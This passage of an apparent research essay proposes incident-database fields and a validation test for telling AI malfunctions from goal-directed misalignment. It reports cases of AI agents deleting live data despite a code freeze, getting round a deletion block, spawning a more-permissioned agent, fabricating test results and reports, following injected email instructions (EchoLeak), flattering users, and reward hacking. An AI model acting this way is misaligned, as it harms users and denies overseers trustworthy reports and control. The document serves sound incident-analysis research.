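| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure mode | Public reports | 150 | Alpha 0.67 |
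| Tang and colleagues | Cause of a breakdown | Evidence from session logs | 100 | 65% exact match |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether a mismatch in traits led to the incident | News reports and a model's answers | 100 | Kappa 0.87 |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | Failure mode | Incidents with a documented root cause | 150 | Kappa 0.84, after reconciliation |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, in four categories | Service incidents | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |

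These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different statistics and categories. Still, the two studies of technical failures have some of the highest agreement, partly because neither required its coders to decide what a model was trying to do. *Compound AI System Reliability* used only incidents for which someone had already analysed the root cause. The study of outages sorted faults by where they lay: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. Engineers can often determine this by inspecting the system.

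Jiao and colleagues' result is the most relevant to incident databases, because their coders relied on the same kind of public reports. Their alpha for failure modes is at the bottom of the range for tentative conclusions, and they treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. Coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use. That distinction depends partly on what a person intended, which should be easier to judge than what a model intended.

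### Two studies that use the word "misalignment"

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call a system misaligned if it performed a task with different traits from those workers would have preferred. When a legal chatbot invents citations, for example, they class it as "imaginative" where lawyers wanted it to be "practical". Most engineers would call that a capability failure, so the study's kappa of 0.87 doesn't show that people can recognise misalignment in the usual sense. By the study's definition, misalignment caused 179 of the 214 workplace incidents analysed (about 84%).

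The coders also saw the model's answers first and recorded whether they agreed with them. This tends to raise agreement, because people often accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In an earlier step, the researchers independently labelled 100 incidents by whether each had happened at work. Their kappa was lower, at 0.79, even though that question seems much easier.

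Kumar and colleagues published no agreement statistic for their registry of agent incidents because their second reviewer could see the first person's labels.

Tang and colleagues also use "misalignment" broadly, for any breakdown in which a developer visibly objects to what an agent did. But their categories of cause are closer to the ones that matter here, and include losing earlier context, acting too soon, and failing to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. Two researchers independently labelled 100 breakdowns. They agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the six things they recorded, compared with 92% for whether the breakdown had been resolved.

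The 65% comes from a strict measure, because coders could choose several causes and agreed only if they chose exactly the same set. Even so, at most one of them can be exactly right about each of the other 35 breakdowns, so their average accuracy by this measure was no higher than 82.5%. They also had quotations from the sessions, which are much better evidence than a news story.

A language model then labelled all 16,118 breakdowns, about 27% of them as "Cannot Determine". When an agent had misreported its own work, 48% of the causes assigned were "Cannot Determine". Journalists describe such cases as lying, as with the fake data that Replit's agent produced. If the cause is so often unclear from a log of the conversation, a coder with only a newspaper's summary should probably choose "unknown" at least as often.

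### Studies that settle disagreements without counting them

Some studies of causes give no figure for agreement between coders when they describe their methods. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two authors coded the failure modes of 499 incidents and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers used a similar process on 202 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, meeting weekly to compare their codes.

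Discussing disagreements probably improves the labels, since one coder may have noticed a passage that the other missed. But the final dataset records a cause that both coders chose immediately the same way as one they agreed on only after a long discussion. Publishing the original labels alongside the agreed ones would take very little work.

Disagreement between coders can also help improve a taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes a working group that made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 AIAAIC incidents over nine rounds and used alpha to find gaps and contentious definitions. The group classified harms, but the same method would work for causes.

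### No figure for malfunction against misalignment

There appears to be no published figure for how often coders agree on GMF's failure causes, although Pittaras and McGregor proposed a minimum standard for agreement. It also seems that no one has measured how often coders agree on whether an incident record shows a system malfunctioning or competently pursuing something nobody wanted.

Tang and colleagues' categories don't distinguish the reasons an agent didn't follow an instruction. Their most common cause, at 36%, is "Instruction-Following Failure", which covers agents that received an instruction and didn't follow it. The label could apply to an agent that misapplied the instruction or to one that disregarded it to finish sooner.

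There is some reason to expect low agreement between coders. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), three reviewers rated how well laboratory studies tested for particular properties. For Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, which included the blackmail experiments, all three gave the same rating on whether it measured self-preservation, but each gave a different rating on whether it measured strategic deception. The reviewers were judging the quality of a study rather than the cause of an incident, but they had a controlled experiment to examine, whereas incident coders usually have only a few news articles.

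Until someone measures agreement on this question, a database could report how much its totals depend on disputed labels. Kumar and colleagues did this for a different question, whether an AI agent had itself taken the harmful action. They marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable. Among records in which the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm, but the figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how they resolved the debatable cases. A count of misalignment could also be reported as a range, from the number of records that both coders marked as misalignment to the number that at least one did. In the worked example, where each coder counted four cases, the range would be two to six.

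## Fields that could separate capability failures from goal-directed behaviour

Databases could help separate malfunctions from misalignment by asking coders several narrow questions, such as whether someone had told the system not to do what it did, and whether it tried another route when something blocked it. A single field asking coders to choose between the two would be simpler, but coders with only news reports would often have to guess, and other researchers couldn't check the guess. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of a scheme based on narrower questions.

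### A chain of causes for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, August 2025) draws on human factors methods, which investigators in aviation and other dangerous industries use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes. One sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation. If a pilot lands too fast, for example, the investigator also asks about the weather, who approved the flight and how the airline trains its crews.

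The chain that Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents has three classes of cause.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Development choices that stay the same from one use to the next | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) |
| Contextual factors | The conditions of a particular use | A vague task, a tool with too much access, a web page containing hidden instructions |
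| Cognitive errors | Visible flaws in how the agent handled the task | Overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out an action wrongly |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come just before the harm. The word "cognitive" isn't meant to imply a human-like mind. Suppose a coding assistant has to add payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or not realise that subscribers need to be billed regularly (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one was available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

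These stages are useful because an agent that never noticed an instruction needs a different fix from one that noticed it and chose to do something else. But the framework classes both as errors. It also counts performing "an unintended or undesirable task" as a cognitive error, such as manipulating a user into buying a product instead of finding one that meets their needs. Skilful manipulation is misalignment, but the framework puts it in the same class as misreading a user's request.

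A coder could come closer to identifying goal-directed behaviour by combining two entries from the framework's longer list. One is feedback that rewards a poor substitute for the real goal, such as human approval, and the other is a decision that prioritises the wrong goal. Neither entry specifies what evidence would show that the agent pursued a wrong goal rather than just being confused.

### The evidence an investigator needs

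Ezell and colleagues are much more specific about what developers should keep. Their main case is EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it.

Public accounts show that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious text, but not why the model followed it. As Ezell and colleagues point out, the model may have mistaken the commands for a trusted user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email, the text the model received at each step, and its reasoning and output.

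They recommend that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact version of the model, and basic facts about its tools. Developers should keep more sensitive material and show it to investigators on request:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and the scaffolding, including the model's written reasoning
- a change log for each version of the model, covering its training data, feedback and training methods
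- what each tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after the agent used it
- the settings and access that an investigator needs to run the incident again

The change log is the most useful of these for finding a training-level cause. The model's written reasoning can help with every class of cause, but Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that if developers penalise a model for reasoning about reward hacking, the model can learn to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know what the reasoning contains and whether the developer rewarded or penalised it during training.

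### Other recent proposals

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, published by Harleen Kaur Sidhu, Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues in July 2026, includes a reporting template. Reporters are meant to describe "observable system behaviour" without causal explanations, which go in a separate part of the form. There, they can tick any number of suspected factors, such as a data issue, a model issue or user behaviour, or choose "unknown". Initial, follow-up and final reports share an identifier, so a later finding can correct an early one. The main weakness for studying misalignment is that "model issue" would cover both a model that can't detect glass and one that has learned to deceive.

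Sidhu and colleagues also compare existing forms. The European Commission's draft includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes for the final report. A 2025 proposal from CSET includes a request for technical documents such as model cards and datasheets. Either could elicit evidence of misalignment, but neither includes a direct request for it.

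Kumar and colleagues' agent registry separates harm that an attacker triggered from harm that an agent did unprompted. Of its 487 records, 92 are "safety failures", which had no attacker. The registry codes Replit's agent as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had delegated. Kumar and colleagues also apply ten codes from OWASP, a computer security organisation. One of these, "Rogue Agents", covers harmful or deceptive behaviour, so a coder could apply it to an agent that was destructive but not deceptive.

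### A minimal set of fields

The table below combines these proposals with the kinds of evidence that mattered in the cases investigators have examined most closely. No database has adopted it.

| Field | Allowed values | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Free text, limited to actions and effects | A log, a witness or visible damage |
| Instruction or limit in force | Explicit; implied; conflicting; none; not determinable | The wording, and whether the system still had it when it acted |
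| Shown ability | Had done the task correctly in similar conditions; had failed at it; not determinable | Earlier runs or test results |
| Response to obstacles | Met none; stopped; got round a fault; got round a restriction; not determinable | A log showing the obstacle and what the system did next |
| False accounts | None; false with no benefit to the system; false in a way that would help it; not determinable | The statement, and evidence that it was false |
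| Reruns | None; or the condition changed, with the rates before and after | The same model and settings, and the number of runs |
| Training-level cause | Established; probable; looked for but not found; not determinable | Training records, or a model retrained without the suspected cause |
| Who asserts each cause | The system; user; developer; journalist; coder; independent investigator | A named source |
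| Confidence in each cause | Known; probable; possible; not determinable | A quoted passage and a short reason |
| Rival explanations still open | Any number, or none | What would rule out each one |

Public accounts sometimes leave out the instruction or rule that a system broke. The forum post *V&V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* criticises OpenAI for publishing an incident report that never mentions its Model Spec, even though the model had broken one of the Spec's rules. One of OpenAI's fixes was to train the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, so a coder would also want to know whether the model still had the instruction when it acted.

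Getting round an obstacle is a sign of goal-directedness, but it is often good behaviour. If a download fails and a coding agent tries another server, most users will be pleased. It matters more if the obstacle was a restriction. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an agent recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. In another, Google's Gemini, which was limited to planning, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make changes.

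False accounts are most informative when they would help the system, for example by winning approval or preventing a correction, because a confused system should also make mistakes that hurt it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug, then manufactured results that made the fix appear to work. It said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A coder should record the manufactured results in the field for false accounts, and the stated motive only as the system's assertion.

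No single field is enough to distinguish a wrong aim from confusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one incident in ten involves an agent with a wrong aim, and that such agents get round a restriction in 60% of incidents while confused agents do so in 10%. A workaround would then raise the probability of a wrong aim from 10% to 40%. If helpful falsehoods are three times as common among agents with a wrong aim as among confused agents, also finding a helpful falsehood would raise the probability to 67%. The second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful if both come from one screenshot.

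Reruns are stronger evidence because they test what the explanations predict. OpenAI has replayed a small set of internal environments in which a model had taken misaligned actions, adding new safeguards. The company was testing whether its monitoring caught the actions, but the same method could test why the model took them.

### "Not determinable" and multiple causes

If coders can't record that the evidence is insufficient, they have to guess or leave the field blank. A blank looks the same as a record that nobody has coded. Entering "no" is worse, because it treats missing evidence as evidence of absence. Suppose the sources for 100 incidents describe a workaround in 10, rule one out in 20 and give no evidence either way in 70. If coders enter "no" for the 70, workarounds appear in 10% of incidents. If researchers drop the 70 instead, the figure is 33%. The true figure could be anywhere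 from 10% to 80%.

That much missing evidence is realistic. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records didn't establish whether a safeguard had worked. They treat these cases as unknown, not as evidence that there was no safeguard. "Not determinable" also makes a record more useful to investigators because it shows them what they still need to find out.

Coders must also be able to record several causes for one incident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, has lessons for both security and alignment. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the company identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the attack, including reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Allowing several labels is practical, since Kumar and colleagues assigned an average of 2.14 OWASP codes to each record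 within that scheme's scope.

Incident databases need separate fields for causes that operate together and explanations that compete. A coder can record wrong permissions and a flawed training reward together, because both can contribute to the same action. But an agent that completely lost an instruction can't also have deliberately disregarded it in the same action, so recording both as contributing causes would hide the fact that only one can be right.

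### The Replit deletion and the GPT-4o rollback

The table fills in the fields for the two cases from 2025.

| Field | Replit deletion | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The agent deleted a customer's live data and said a rollback was impossible; he also found invented data and reports | ChatGPT praised bad plans and a user's claim to have stopped taking medication |
| Instruction or limit in force | Explicit: a code freeze; whether the agent still had the instruction is not determinable | Conflicting: the Model Spec opposed sycophancy, but the system prompt reportedly told the model to match the user's "vibe" |
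| Shown ability | Not determinable; the customer reported more than one broken freeze | Not determinable for the updated model; OpenAI considered the earlier version less sycophantic |
| Response to obstacles | Not determinable; the freeze was only an instruction, so nothing may have blocked the agent | Not determinable; OpenAI published no test of whether the model found other ways to flatter |
| False accounts | Rollback: false with no clear benefit. Invented data: would help the agent if it hid bugs, as the customer believed | Undeserved praise, which could win good ratings |
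| Reruns | None of the original agent; researchers rebuilt the event with other models | No controlled rerun published |
| Training-level cause | Not determinable | Probable: a change in reward signals |
| Who asserts each cause | Shared database: the customer and Replit. Panic: the agent | Reward change: OpenAI. System prompt: an OpenAI model designer |
| Confidence in each cause | Shared database: known. Reason for breaking the freeze: not determinable | Reward change: probable. System prompt: possible |
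| Rival explanations still open | The agent lost the instruction, misjudged a command, or gave the freeze too little weight | The model had learned to seek approval, or had only a habit of agreeing |

Neither record establishes a learned aim, but they lack different evidence. The Replit agent's full log might be enough to rule out one or two of the explanations. A log of GPT-4o's conversations would add little, because the flattery is already well documented. Researchers would need to test the model in situations where agreeing with the user doesn't win approval. Ezell and colleagues classify GPT-4o's sycophancy as a system factor, which is reasonable given OpenAI's account but doesn't distinguish an aim from a habit.

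The fields distinguish the two causes more clearly when a case has better evidence. For Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package, a coder could record that, in reruns, the model was no less likely to proceed when it had stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. A coder would have no comparable result to enter for the delivery robot that hit a bus shelter, and one rival explanation, that the robot couldn't detect glass, accounts for everything in the report. MIT's subdomains could also separate these two incidents, but the labels don't include evidence that a researcher could use to check them.

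### Objections

These ten fields may still rely on guesswork, because a coder who already suspects scheming could record any second attempt as a workaround and any false statement as a cover-up. Requiring a quoted passage for each value would help, because a second coder could check it. Coders could also fill in the fields about behaviour before reading anyone's explanation.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead told their classifying model to assume a mundane error whenever a case was unclear. That reduces false alarms but records uncertain cases as errors, so "not determinable" is a better default here. They also advise more caution when the main evidence is a model's written reasoning than when it is the model's visible actions. These measures reduce guesswork, but deciding whether a false statement would have helped a system will always take some judgement.

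Developers are a harder problem because they could withhold logs or choose the label that makes them look best. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some details of the attack after publishing its technical report. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged that there wasn't yet a "clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has since published its own framework, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

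Recording who asserts each cause would at least help readers distinguish a developer's explanation from an independent finding. If only the developer can check an explanation, coders could also rate it no higher than "probable", as in the GPT-4o record. That limit would have been appropriate for Anthropic's first account of its incidents, which the company later withdrew.

Adding fields to a database doesn't oblige companies to hand over logs, and a log may not exist by the time anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a customer recognised an incident two months later, the evidence could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, and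 extending the period if someone opens an investigation. They also argue that governments can require companies to report the relevant information, which is probably the only way to fully prevent companies from withholding it.

The fields don't make rare categories reliable, so researchers should still report a range with any count of misalignment. But workarounds and false accounts are probably more common than misalignment, because confused systems produce them too. Researchers could therefore measure agreement about them with smaller samples.

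The practical objection is that coders won't finish the records. When Paeth and colleagues counted, only about a quarter of incidents had GMF or CSET labels, even though those schemes didn't require anyone to look for logs. Kumar and colleagues' field for an agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 of their records.

A database could reduce the work by coding in two stages. For every incident, coders would record the observed behaviour, the instruction in force and who asserts the cause. They would complete the other fields only if a system broke an explicit limit or gave a false account, or if someone with access to the evidence had proposed a training-level cause. If a full record took 20 minutes, two coders working independently would need a total of 1,200 hours to code 1,800 incidents, but only 100 hours to code 150. The few incidents with long logs would take more time. The two-stage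 approach would miss some misalignment that nobody had noticed, so coders should also complete a random sample of the remaining records.

### A test that the fields could fail

The fields are worth adopting only if they help coders identify causes correctly. Agreement between coders can't show this, so testing them requires some incidents whose true cause is known.

Researchers could create 30 matched pairs of simulated incidents. In each pair, an agent does the same forbidden thing, such as changing a live billing system. In one version, the researchers remove the instruction forbidding the action from the agent's context before it acts. In the other, they leave the instruction in place and use a model they trained to put finishing tasks above everything else. They would then rerun both versions with the instruction in place to check that only the second agent still takes the forbidden action.

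Researchers already plant behaviours in this way. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes an exercise in which an auditor questions a model to discover a deliberately inserted misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's reward-hacking variant of Claude Opus 4.8 is another model whose behaviour has a training-level cause known in advance.

A writer who hasn't been told the causes would turn each log into a short news story. The researchers would shuffle the 60 stories together with 60 real incident records, so that coders couldn't assume that half of the cases were misalignment. Three groups of coders would then work independently, with at least two people in each:

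- one group fills in the fields from the stories and records alone
- another fills in the fields with the simulated agents' logs as well
- a third gets the same material as the second, but answers a single question: malfunction, misalignment or not determinable

Before coding begins, the researchers would set a rule for classifying each incident from its fields. Otherwise they could adjust the rule until it gave the right answers.

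The clearest evidence against the fields would be if coders who used them with logs did no better than coders who answered the single question. The coders using the fields with logs should also do better than chance. Someone who guessed on all 60 simulated incidents would get 39 or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so 39 correct answers would be a reasonable minimum.

Low agreement between coders would also be a bad sign for the fields. In the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts for evidence of scheming and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70. Coders who have logs should come close to that when they fill in the fields, although the comparison is rough because the reviewers gave each post a single score.

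Testing should check whether coders choose "not determinable" too rarely or too often. Coders who have only the stories should choose it often, because the stories leave out the cause. If they gave confident verdicts and were wrong about half the time, that would suggest they were guessing because of how the fields are designed. If coders with full logs still chose it for nearly every incident, the threshold for a verdict would be too high for the fields to be useful.

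Planted aims may be cruder than those that arise by accident, so the researchers should also include the few real incidents that outsiders or developers have investigated. These incidents are an imperfect check on the coders' answers, because the causes given for them are partly the developers' own conclusions and many coders will have read about them.

If coders working from logs can separate the pairs but those working from news stories cannot, the fields work and the press reports are the obstacle. Money would then be better spent on getting logs than on refining the taxonomy. If coders fail even with logs, the distinction may be too unclear to code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", at least for current models. They expect mistakes to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviours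 as models improve, so researchers would need to repeat the test with newer models.
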